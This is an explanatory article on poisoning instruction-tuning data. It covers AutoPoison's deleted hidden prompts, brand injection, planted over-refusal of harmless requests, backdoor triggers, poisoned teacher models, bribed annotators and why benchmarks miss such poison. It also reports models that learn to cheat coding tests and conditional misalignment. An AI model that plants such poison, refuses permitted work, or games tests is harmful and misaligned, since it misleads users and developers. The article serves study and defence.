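# Poisoning instruction-tuning data through the prompts that generate it

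## What is instruction-tuning data, and what does it mean to poison it?

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue, into an assistant that does what its users ask. Each training example pairs an instruction, such as a question or a request for a summary, with an answer for the model to imitate. Data poisoning means planting examples in this data to make the trained model behave as an attacker wants. The model might recommend a certain brand, criticize a certain politician, or refuse requests it could easily fulfill. Human annotators once wrote most of the answers, but other language models now write a large and growing share. An attacker can use the same models to write poisoned examples that read like competent, ordinary work.

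Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, describe the usual order of training. Developers first teach a model to predict the next word across a vast amount of unstructured text, a stage known as pre-training, and then train it on a far smaller set of instructions and responses to make it useful. The first stage leaves a model that knows a great deal and follows instructions badly. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, give the loss for the second stage, the quantity that training tries to make small. In slightly tidied notation it is

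$$\ell(f, p, r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|r|} \log f(r_i \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the instruction, *r* is the answer, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's *i*-th token (a word or a piece of one). The function *f* gives the probability that the model assigns to that token, based on the instruction and the answer so far. A token assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Lowering the sum makes the given answer more probable. The model is conditioned on the instruction but not rewarded for predicting it. The sum also doesn't measure whether the answer is honest or whether the developer would have approved of it.

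Whoever writes the answers therefore sets the model's behaviour. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, shows developers doing this deliberately. The team generated an entire training corpus from a fixed set of sources, mostly 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and made the answer a refusal, a correction or a hedge in 20% of its question-and-answer examples. Without these, every training question would have had a confident answer, and the model would have learned always to give one. An attacker who adds refusals of harmless questions uses the same method to make the model refuse too much.

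Instruction tuning takes little data. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) contrasts the trillions of tokens common in pre-training with instruction-tuning efforts that did well on roughly 10,000 conversations. The usual explanation is that the model has already learned knowledge and grammar in pre-training, so the pairs only have to teach it how to use them. For the same reason, a few bad pairs can also change how the model behaves. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) put 52 poisoned examples into a set of about 52,000, and the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%.

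### Who writes the answers now

The dataset of 52,000 examples was used to train Alpaca, a Stanford model from 2023. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites Alpaca as an example of a growing trend of taking instruction data from another model, in this case GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model that was itself instruction-tuned. The training loss is the same when a model writes the data. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy used in such training, the researchers keep the original prompts, replace the answers with those of a "teacher" model, and train a "student" model on them with the standard objective.

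Instruction-tuning data can now consist mostly of answers generated by other models. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 2,268,468 instruction-tuning examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version. By its counts, QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated the answers to about 1.77 million of them, nearly four in five. DeepSeek R1, also a Chinese model, generated most of the rest, including new answers even to the 6,800 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. For the version without long reasoning, the team replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from the newer GPT-4.1.

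NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses different teacher models for different subjects. GLM-5 supplied candidate answers for chat, GPT-OSS-120B wrote the competitive programming data, and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 3.7 million mathematics samples. Developers also reuse such data from one another. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on a synthetic instruction dataset that NVIDIA had published, whose examples came from Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. A slant in one of those models would have had to pass through NVIDIA and EngGPT2's developer to reach EngGPT2's users, and the developer would have received it under NVIDIA's name.

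Developers know that a model can pick up a teacher model's traits by training on its answers. The Olmo team filtered out responses that mentioned other model developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, but these filters covered only traits that someone had thought to look for.

### Poisoned examples, crude and fluent

Poisoning predates chatbots, and the research surveyed in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) developed largely around classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The attacker typically wanted the classifier to choose wrong categories. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to instruction-tuned models. Its trigger, the part of a user's request that switches on the planted behaviour, was the phrase "James Bond", a stand-in for any name an attacker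 might care about.

In their first experiment, they trained models on ten datasets for judging sentiment and toxicity, with poisoned examples in five of them, and tested on thirteen other datasets. Every test input was negative in tone and mentioned James Bond. With 100 poisoned examples in the training data, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of these inputs as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Each dataset supplied only about 500 examples, so the poison rate (the poisoned share of the training set) was around 2%, some twenty times the rate in the Joe Biden experiment.

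Those 100 examples were "dirty-label", meaning hostile sentences about James Bond were marked as positive, and anyone who read them would have seen the mismatch. Wan and colleagues also tried clean-label examples, which are harder to spot because every label is correct. The misreading rate fell to 55.6%. Using 400 clean-label examples raised it to 77.6%, still below the dirty-label rate.

The second experiment aimed to break the model on any task whenever the trigger phrase appeared. The method looks crude, since the poisoned answers were either a random token or the phrase itself. One training question asked how often a Chopin society awards a prize, and the poisoned answer was "James Bond". When the phrase appeared, models trained on such pairs produced outputs that averaged two characters, while the correct answers averaged 28. Larger models were easier to poison in the sentiment experiment,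 but in this one the largest model, at 11 billion parameters, lost the least accuracy (25 points on average, against 37 for the smallest).

Fluent poison doesn't alert users the way a single letter in place of a summary would. Chaudhari and colleagues give an example from a model that had learned a planted advertisement. Asked to summarize a customer's review complaining that a glass broke and cut their feet, the model reports the defect accurately, then suggests looking for alternatives on "Gibble Shopping".

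This shift changed what clean-label means. An open-ended question has no single correct label to preserve, so *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* instead requires the poisoned answer to be grammatical, make sense and respond to the instruction, which rules out random tokens. The measure of success also changed. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, which still uses classification tasks, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) define attack success rate as the share of test inputs that the model wrongly assigns to the attacker's chosen category. For free-form answers, the natural counterpart is the share of relevant answers that show the planted behaviour, such as mentioning a brand, taking a slant or refusing to answer.

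Xu and colleagues also showed that a model's behaviour doesn't depend only on the answers in its training data. They rewrote only the instructions in a small share of examples and left all the answers correct, yet their strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on four datasets. Training teaches the model to link instructions with answers, so tampering with either can teach it a false link.

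The literature uses "targeted" and "untargeted" in two ways. In the older sense, which Zhao and colleagues follow, an untargeted attack tries to make a model worse in general, while a targeted one aims at particular inputs or outcomes. For Chaudhari and colleagues, an untargeted attack spreads a specific bias, such as an advertisement, over as many tasks as possible, while a targeted attack confines the same bias to one task, so that general quality checks are likely to miss it. Only this second sense suits fluent poison, because the attacker doesn't want to make the model worse. An untargeted attack of this kind needs no trigger. In a targeted one, the chosen task or subject serves as the trigger, as Joe Biden did for Yan and colleagues.

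### Where the attacker's words get in

The most direct way to poison instruction-tuning data is to change the prompt that produces the answers. Someone who generates training data with a model can add a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to mention a brand name or refuse to answer, then publish the answer with the original instruction, leaving out the added sentence. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* introduced a method based on this principle, called AutoPoison.

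Models also write the instructions, which gives attackers a second way to poison the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used technique, Self-Instruct, that starts with a small set of human-written seed tasks and repeatedly prompts a model to produce new tasks and their answers. A seed task containing an attacker's text could influence whatever the model generates with that task in its prompt. Seeds often come from open sources. For its chat data, NVIDIA started with prompts from LMArena and WildChat, two public collections of messages people have sent to chatbots.

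The poison can also come from the teacher model. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this case with two developers, A and B. A trains a model on a corpus that contains poison. B asks A's model a list of questions and trains a new model on the replies. The attacker doesn't touch B's data or influence B's questions, so the poison reaches B only if A's model happens to include it in its replies.

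None of these routes requires control over training. Wan and colleagues assume an attacker who can place 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool but has no access to the model's weights. The attacker in Chaudhari and colleagues' paper adds examples once, before the teacher's instruction tuning, and doesn't know the architecture of the teacher or the student. Yan and colleagues describe two ways to get the examples into the pool. The attacker can publish a dataset and promote it until a developer adopts it, or sell annotation services. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a route through contractors. Developers buy data from vendors, who hire large numbers of remote workers with little supervision. An attacker need only pay a few of these workers, who can always defend a slanted answer as a matter of style.

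The papers argue that poisoning is realistic because developers buy and borrow data, and the model reports confirm that developers do this. NVIDIA worked with outside vendors on its hardest search tasks. It also took about 21,700 examples from OpenResearcher, a public dataset, without regenerating them, and the filter it describes for that set concerned licences. But developers often borrow only a dataset's prompts. The Olmo team reused prompts from WildChat and had DeepSeek R1 write new answers, which would have removed any poison in the old ones. The team did keep the answers in two other published sets, OpenThoughts3 and SYNTHETIC-2, and poison of the AutoPoison kind could survive only there. Wan and colleagues concede a similar obstacle for poison that arrives through a chatbot's users. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on a small fraction of what users submitted, so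 any one submission would probably not have been used in training.

The difficulty of poisoning a large dataset depends largely on whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. A rate of 0.1% meant 52 examples in Alpaca's data but would mean nearly 2,300 in the Olmo 3 mix, which is a lot for a few bribed contractors to get past a vendor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number needed stayed nearly the same as the dataset grew, and they saw the same dynamics when they poisoned fine-tuning. If that holds generally, larger instruction sets give no protection by dilution. But their attacks planted backdoors, which change the model's behavior only when a trigger appears, so clean examples without the trigger do little to counteract them. If the attacker instead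 wants the model to name a brand in any answer, with no trigger, every clean answer that leaves the brand out works against the attack, so the share may well matter more than the number.

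## How does a hidden instruction get into training data that never shows it?

AutoPoison, the method from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, deletes the attacker's instruction once a model has followed it. The procedure starts from a clean pair {*p*, *r*} of an instruction and a good answer. The attacker puts some extra words *c*, the adversarial context, in front of *p* and sends the combined prompt *p<sub>adv</sub>* to an existing language model *O*, the oracle model. The oracle's reply, *r<sub>adv</sub>*, then replaces *r*:

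$$p_{adv} = c + p, \qquad r_{adv} = \mathcal{O}(p_{adv}), \qquad \{p, r\} \rightarrow \{p, r_{adv}\}$$

The published pair contains *p* and not *p<sub>adv</sub>*, so *c* appears nowhere in it.

In the paper's example, the clean instruction asks for three ideas for a fun dinner party. The attacker adds "Answer the following question and include 'McDonald's' in your answer" before it. The oracle replies with a McDonald's-themed party, where guests dress as the chain's characters, eat and play games. The attacker then deletes the added sentence and pairs the reply with the original question, so someone reading the dataset would see an ordinary question with a usable, if slightly odd, answer. To produce refusals instead of advertising, the attacker only has to change the added sentence to one asking the oracle to explain why it cannot answer. Neither request looks harmful, so an oracle trained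 to turn down dangerous requests is unlikely to refuse either one.

Like the attackers in the other papers, this attacker can add training examples but cannot see the model or control its training. The attacker's only other need is access to an oracle. The researchers mostly used GPT-3.5-turbo as the oracle, which OpenAI sells as a service, but they also tried Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

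They chose which instructions to poison from a random pool of 5,200 examples, a tenth of a public dataset with clean answers written by GPT-4. They kept the dataset's size fixed, so each poisoned answer replaced the clean one. This makes the attacker's job a little easier than it might be in practice. If a developer also had the original dataset, the model would train on both answers to the same question, and the clean answer would work against the poisoned one.

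Deleting the context hides the attack, but it also changes what the model learns. The oracle mentioned McDonald's because its prompt asked for it, but the instruction in the training example is only a plain question about dinner parties. Training can therefore lower the loss only by making the brand more likely after plain questions. The poisoned examples cover many unrelated subjects and have little in common except the brand, so the model should learn to bring it up by default. If this explanation is right, leaving the request in the training prompt should largely prevent that default. Researchers have since run experiments of this kind on behaviours other than advertising.

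### The same operation for benign ends

Developers were already training models to behave as if they still had a prompt that had been removed. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) called this context distillation. The researchers had a prompt that made a model more helpful, honest and harmless, but it took up part of the limited text the model could process at once and required extra computation on every request.

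Training the model on the prompt's own text would not have had the same effect as giving it the prompt. In the paper's example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model trained on that list doesn't predict 64 straight away, although it will continue the counting pattern once a sequence is under way. Similarly, training a model on the text of an attacker's request would make it more likely to write such requests, which doesn't help the attacker.

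Context distillation instead trains the model on what the prompt does to its answers. A teacher receives the context *c* and the query *p*, a student receives only *p*, and training brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, p)\;\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p)\big)$$

The KL divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. If the teacher writes sample answers and the student trains on them with the ordinary loss, the expected loss equals this divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. AutoPoison's pairs are therefore training data for context distillation, where the context is a request to mention McDonald's.

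In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) used the method to build three kinds of context into a model: task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, such as the steps for adding eight-digit numbers. On a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, distilling the worked examples beat training on them directly by 9%.

Benign context distillation usually needs more access than an AutoPoison attacker has. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines context distillation as using the same model for teacher and student. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes an answer without the context, and training then moves the student towards the tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability when given the context. This requires control of the training run and access to the teacher's probabilities. The AutoPoison attacker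 has neither, and passes only finished text from one company's model to whatever model the victim is training.

### What happens when the request stays in

In 2025 two groups independently tested a technique they called inoculation prompting, which reverses AutoPoison's last step. They took training answers that showed an unwanted behaviour and added a request for that behaviour to the prompts. At test time they left the request out, and the models showed the behaviour much less than models trained without the request.

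The experiment closest to AutoPoison comes from Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to answer ordinary instructions playfully and briefly, then trained the same model on its answers. They worded the training prompts as plain requests for a response in one run, as in AutoPoison, and as requests for a brief response in the other. Both models became almost equally playful. The first also became brief, but the second became hardly any briefer, although its training answers were just as short.

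Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Let *T*\* be the level of a trait in the training answers, and *T<sub>c</sub>* the level that the model already shows before training when the prompt requests the trait. Training then changes the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts by

$$\Delta T = k\,(T^{*} - T_c)$$

where *k* describes how well the change carries over from prompts with the request to prompts without it. In their tests *k* was close to 1, and somewhat lower for large effects. Suppose that a model never mentions a brand unprompted, mentions it in 95% of answers when asked, and trains on answers that all mention it. With the request left in, training has only five percentage points to make up. With the request removed, *T<sub>c</sub>* becomes the model's ordinary level of zero, and training has to supply all 100.

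The formula's predictions are only partly right. It correctly predicts that requests which bring out more of a behaviour protect better against learning it, and Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five cases. In the fifth case, they trained a model with no instruction tuning on code that cheated its tests. None of their requests made this model cheat before training, so the formula predicts no protection, yet some requests protected it well. This exception matters here because AutoPoison's main experiments also began with models that had no instruction tuning. Perhaps such a model learns to follow requests during the same training, early enough for the request to account for the behaviour.

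The protection might instead have come from having any unusual sentence in the training prompts. Such a sentence could act as a cue, so that the model learns to show the behaviour only when the sentence is there. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shifting the Gradient* by training a model on deliberately malicious answers. The model acquired 97% as much of the trait with random sentences in the prompts as it did with no added prompt, and 95% as much with neutral instructions. Using a single prompt to request malice prevented almost all of it, but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals, a harmless habit in the same data.

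The matching prompts also lowered the untrained model's average loss on the malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it slightly. This fits the idea that the request "explains away" the behaviour, leaving less for the model to learn in training. Grant and colleagues still consider the mechanism unsettled, and they averaged the loss over all the words of an answer, not just the malicious ones.

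Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inoculation Prompting* that a prompt can request a behaviour without naming it, as long as the model connects the prompt with the behaviour. They first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob." When later given neutral prompts, the model answered in capitals but not in Spanish, much as if the training prompt had asked for Spanish outright. A parallel test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

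These experiments all add a request to training prompts, but *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) removes one, as AutoPoison does. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one wrong test, along with an instruction to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them. The model cheated in 28% of its answers. They discarded those answers and trained it only on the honest ones. When they kept the instruction in the training data, the model cheated less than before training. When they removed it, the model cheated more, nearly as much as one trained entirely on cheating answers with the instruction left in.

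A deleted prompt can influence a model even through answers that don't do what the prompt asked. The influence probably came through the reasoning before each solution. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. AutoPoison's examples contain no such reasoning, and Azarbal and colleagues didn't train on the solutions alone, so the effect may not extend to plain answers. The effect also depended on how often the model cheated before training. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the honest solutions, whether or not the prompt was kept, but it still cheated more when the prompt was removed than when it was kept.

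Keeping the request in the training data doesn't eliminate the harmful behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models trained to write insecure code for users who said they wanted it for teaching. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful answers to standard test questions, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful when the researchers framed the same questions as class materials.

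They found a stronger case in a model trained on a few answers that fit Hitler's biography, with a prompt during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the trained copies never or almost never gave their name as Hitler without that prompt, but did so nearly every time with it. Some also did so often when the prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best revive a suppressed behaviour put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training, though this evidence is correlational.

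The request therefore affects when the behaviour appears more than whether the model learns it. This supports the explanation of AutoPoison, but adds that a model tends to show a planted behaviour in contexts like those it trained on. In AutoPoison, those contexts are ordinary questions with nothing added, which is also what users type.

### How natural the poisoned text looks

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* gives another reason to let a model write the poison. Text written by one language model tends to be predictable, or "low in entropy", to another, so training has to change the model only slightly to make a poisoned answer likely, which lowers the risk of damaging its other abilities. As evidence, the paper compares model-written poison with poison made by hand. For content injection, the researchers inserted the phrase "at McDonald's" at a random place in the existing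 answer. For refusals, they used the same apology for every instruction. They scored all 5,200 examples in the pool on three measures.

- Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A score of 4 means that a model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores indicate more fluent text.
- Coherence measures how close an instruction and its answer are in meaning. Another model turns each into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
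- MAUVE compares a whole collection of answers with the original ones. It equals 1 when the two collections have the same distribution and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

| Training answers | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Injection, AutoPoison | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Injection, by hand | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Refusal, AutoPoison | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
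| Refusal, by hand | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

AutoPoison's text was much more fluent than the handmade text in both attacks, and its refusals had a lower perplexity than the clean answers. The handmade refusals did badly on the other two measures because one fixed sentence can't relate to thousands of different instructions or resemble the variety of the original answers. But for injection, the handmade poison scored higher on both measures because it left the original answer intact apart from one phrase, while the oracle wrote a new answer around the brand. A high MAUVE score here shows only that little has changed, and a reader would still notice a misplaced "at McDonald's".

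The comparison supports the claim about fluency better than the claim about learning. GPT-4 wrote the clean answers, so the table doesn't compare human writing with a model's, and a person could do better by hand than random insertion. The perplexities came from Vicuna-7B, a separate chatbot, so they don't show how predictable the text was to the models being trained. Those models mentioned the brand more often after training on AutoPoison's examples than on the handmade ones, but this could also be because the brand was central to the oracle's answers and incidental in the handmade ones.

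The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the oracle's answers to a standard set of chatbot test questions. Clean answers averaged 8.07 out of 10, answers that mentioned the brand 7.95, and refusals 4.36. The researchers argue that the refusals would still escape notice because clean examples are far more numerous and their scores vary widely. A single low score would not stand out, but a developer who discarded the lowest-rated examples would remove a much larger share of the refusals than of the answers that mentioned the brand.

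According to the paper, the quality of the examples depends on the oracle's ability, and some replies may not follow the attacker's instruction. A reply that leaves out the brand goes into the dataset as an ordinary answer, so a dataset with a stated poison rate of 5% can contain less than 5% effective poison.

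## How well does content injection work?

Content injection makes a model mention something the attacker chose, such as a brand or a link, in ordinary answers. The AutoPoison researchers tested it in 2023 with the McDonald's examples described above. Models trained on those examples named the brand when answering new questions, and did so more often as the poison rate rose from 1% to 10%. More recent experiments have planted words with only ten examples, though success depended heavily on the word, the task and the training method.

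### The 2023 experiments

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* used three models from Meta's OPT family, released in 2022. They had 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training set held 52,000 examples, so poison rates of 1% and 10% meant 520 and 5,200 poisoned answers. Each model was trained on the whole set three times.

The researchers tested on Dolly, a collection of 15,011 instructions that people had written and answered. The training data, whose answers came from a language model, covers considerably different tasks, so the test shows whether a poisoned model also inserts the brand name when it answers unfamiliar requests. The researchers measured the share of answers that contained the name, counting each answer once no matter how often the name appeared.

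The paper plots these shares but doesn't give the numbers. The quality scores of the models' answers barely changed. A poison rate of 10% raised the perplexity of the largest model's answers from 2.55 to 2.78 and lowered their coherence from 0.68 to 0.66, compared with no poison.

Most of the sample answers mention the brand in a reply that fits the question, though not always truthfully. When asked for famous Swedish companies, a poisoned model listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. When asked for an unpopular opinion, it said that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. An advertiser would be unlikely to want the second answer, but it counts as a success because the measure doesn't depend on what the model says about the brand.

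The researchers also tried three other targets: "Ristorante Pecorino", a name that rarely appears in pre-training text but whose meaning a model can guess; "Snake Emporium", a fictional brand; and a link to a YouTube video. All three worked, and the fictional brand had the largest effect of all. The researchers counted the link only when the model reproduced the address exactly. The 1.3-billion-parameter model often introduced the link sensibly, as a video or a recipe. In a less convincing answer, about the three ingredients of Chantilly cream, it listed sugar twice and then gave the link.

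The attack didn't need a strong oracle. At a poison rate of 5%, examples written by Llama-2-chat-13B affected the 1.3-billion-parameter model about as much as those from GPT-3.5-turbo. An attacker can run the Llama model privately, so a company that sells access to its models could not stop the attack by watching for suspicious requests.

The choice of victim model made more difference. At poison rates up to 5%, Llama-7B mentioned the brand about as often as the similarly sized OPT model, while the newer Llama-2-7B mentioned it less. The researchers conclude that the newer model was more robust. They compared only three models, so the cause could be anything that changed between Llama and Llama 2.

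### Benchmark scores of the poisoned models

A developer might hope that ordinary tests would expose a poisoned model. The researchers ran three on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, for both the brand and the refusal attack. TruthfulQA measures whether a model prefers true statements to false ones, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In MT-Bench, the model writes answers and GPT-4 grades them out of 10. These are the scores at a poison rate of 10%, the highest they used:

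| Training data | TruthfulQA (MC1) | TruthfulQA (MC2) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.252 | 0.399 | 25.39% | 2.03 |
| 10% brand mentions | 0.263 | 0.410 | 25.36% | 2.14 |
| 10% refusals | 0.256 | 0.402 | 25.36% | 2.14 |

MC1 is the share of questions on which the model rates the one correct answer highest, and MC2 is the share of probability it gives to all the true answers. The differences in both are within one standard deviation (about 0.015). The researchers take the three tests together as evidence that the attacks are hard to notice.

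The evidence is weaker than it looks because this model had little ability to lose. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the clean model did no better than that. An average of 2 out of 10 on MT-Bench also leaves little room for a lower score. The model trained on refusals scored slightly above the clean one there, which suggests that MT-Bench scores don't distinguish poor answers from refusals at this level. The multiple-choice tests also usually compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so the model has no chance to name a brand or refuse.

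### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, under more varied conditions. The attacker in this benchmark wants a chosen word to appear when a user asks for one kind of task, and nowhere else. In the main experiment, that task was writing a poem from a title.

The training set contained 1,000 ordinary examples, 50 from each of 20 other tasks, and ten poisoned poems written by GPT-4o. The researchers varied four features of the poisoned answers:

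- The word was a year, a bird, a Central American country or a male pop singer.
- The word was either the same in every answer, such as "Guatemala", or any member of the category.
- It appeared once or five times in each answer.
- The answer was about 100, 500 or 1,000 words long.

They then gave each model 500 new titles. They also gave it 500 requests from 50 unrelated tasks to see whether the word appeared in those answers too. At the middle length, the other three features can be combined in 16 ways.

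Averaged over all models and combinations, the planted word appeared in 38.8% of the answers. Each model's highest rate in any combination was above 70%, except for Mistral-7B's, which was 57.1%. Qwen-3-8B reached 91.5%. The word also appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers to other tasks. Two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged above 1% on those tasks, and no combination exceeded 6.6%.

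These are high rates for ten examples, but the 1% poison rate understates how much the attacker controlled. The 1,000 clean examples included no poems, so every poem the models saw in this training was poisoned. A real dataset might include hundreds of clean poems that would weaken the attack. Poisoning also may not have caused all of the mentions counted as successes. Before training, the models never used the planted words in the unrelated tasks, but the researchers don't report checking this for poems, where birds are common.

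These models' benchmark scores are more informative than OPT's because the models scored between 57% and 82% on MMLU before the attack, high enough for a loss of ability to show. Across MMLU and two other standard tests, the poisoned models' scores differed from the originals' by one percentage point on average, and nearly half of the changes were gains. Sun and colleagues ran these tests for only one combination, a fixed year mentioned five times, but it was among the most effective.

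Other tasks were harder to poison. The average success rate was 22.0% when models expanded a short summary into a story, and 12.3% when they wrote a story around given facts. The researchers attribute the difference to how much freedom each task allows. The poem prompts averaged three words, while the lists of facts averaged 56, so a model writing from facts had less room for an unrelated country or singer. The researchers chose creative tasks because a planted word would stand out in a mathematical answer. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how exposed a model for structured work would be.

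### Length, repetition and the kind of word

Repetition made injection more effective in every model. When the poisoned answers contained a fixed word five times, the models used it in 57.7% of their answers, compared with 26.0% when it appeared once. For words that varied within a category, the rates were 50.4% and 21.1%. Training counts each mention separately, so ten examples with five mentions each reinforce the behavior much more than ten with one.

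Content injection was less successful with longer answers. When a fixed word was mentioned once, average success fell from 33.7% at 100 words to 26.0% at 500 and 11.4% at 1,000. The models may have learned the word less well in longer answers because one word in a thousand contributes little to the training loss.

In a follow-up with Qwen-2-7B, the position of the injected word also affected success. With a year as the word, success at 1,000 words was 13.2% without a fixed position, 45.6% when the year always appeared near the start of the poisoned answers, and 32.2% when it always appeared near the end. The answers were equally long in all three cases, so length alone doesn't give much protection. Perhaps the model learns a word more easily when its position is predictable. The steady decline in the averages also doesn't hold for every model. Without a fixed position, the year appeared in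 only 4.4% of Qwen-2-7B's answers at 500 words, compared with 13.2% at 1,000.

The kind of word determined whether the models learned a general rule or copied what they had seen. The poisoned examples for the year category contained seven different years, but the trained models used 39 on average. With five mentions per example, the attack succeeded in 77.9% of answers for this category, compared with 64.5% for the fixed year "1997". Part of that gap could come from the scoring, since any of 56 years counted as a hit in the category version. For pop singers, the models mostly repeated the two or three names in the poisoned examples, and the attack succeeded in only 12.7% of answers, compared with 50.4% when the target was always Michael Jackson.

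Content injection can work far better for one familiar brand than for another, even in the same model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data, which are pairs of answers used to teach a model to favour the better one. They altered 3% of the pairs so that the preferred answer named a chosen brand or topic whenever the user's request ended with a trigger phrase. In Llama-2-7B, this raised mentions of Starbucks by 95 percentage points but mentions of Tesla by only four. Results for a single brand, such as McDonald's in the main AutoPoison experiment, can therefore be much higher or lower than an attacker would achieve with another.

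It isn't clear whether familiar words are easier to plant. Sun and colleagues had more success with fixed words that are common on the web, such as "birds" and "1997", than with "Guatemala" and "Michael Jackson", but AutoPoison had its largest effect with a brand that doesn't exist. Sun and colleagues also compared only four fixed words, each of a different kind, so the kind of word, rather than how common it is, may explain the difference.

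### The method of training

Most of the PoisonForge results come from models trained with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of a model, which requires a great deal of memory. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product:

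$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n}$$

The rank *r* is much smaller than *m* or *n*. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, the setting in PoisonForge, *B* and *A* together hold about 524,000, or 3% as many. But the low rank also limits the number of directions in which LoRA can change the matrix.

Sun and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three models. The planted word appeared in 43.1% of answers after LoRA and only 4.7% after full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning spreads its changes over so many parameters that ten poisoned examples lose their influence, while LoRA concentrates the changes.

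But the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was also ten times higher for LoRA. Developers commonly use higher rates with LoRA, so the choice was reasonable, but the fully fine-tuned models may have learned less from all their examples, including the clean ones. The researchers compared the methods on general benchmarks but did not compare how well the models learned the 20 clean tasks. On those benchmarks, full fine-tuning changed the original models' scores about half as much as LoRA did, which would fit weaker training overall.

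Other experiments give no evidence that full fine-tuning protects models in general. AutoPoison planted its brand with full fine-tuning, though it used hundreds or thousands of examples and PoisonForge used ten. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found LoRA slightly safer against backdoors. They poisoned 2% of the Alpaca data to make Llama-3.2-3B answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The three attacks they tested succeeded 87% to 93% of the time with full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% with LoRA.

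One theory is that a low-rank update leaves fewer directions in which training could store the effect of a trigger. PoisonForge argues the opposite, that this restriction makes poisoning easier. The results conflict less than the theories do. With around a thousand poisoned examples, both low-rank and full fine-tuning have enough data to learn the behaviour. With ten, the outcome may depend on how strongly training responds to each example, which the learning rate affects as much as the rank does.

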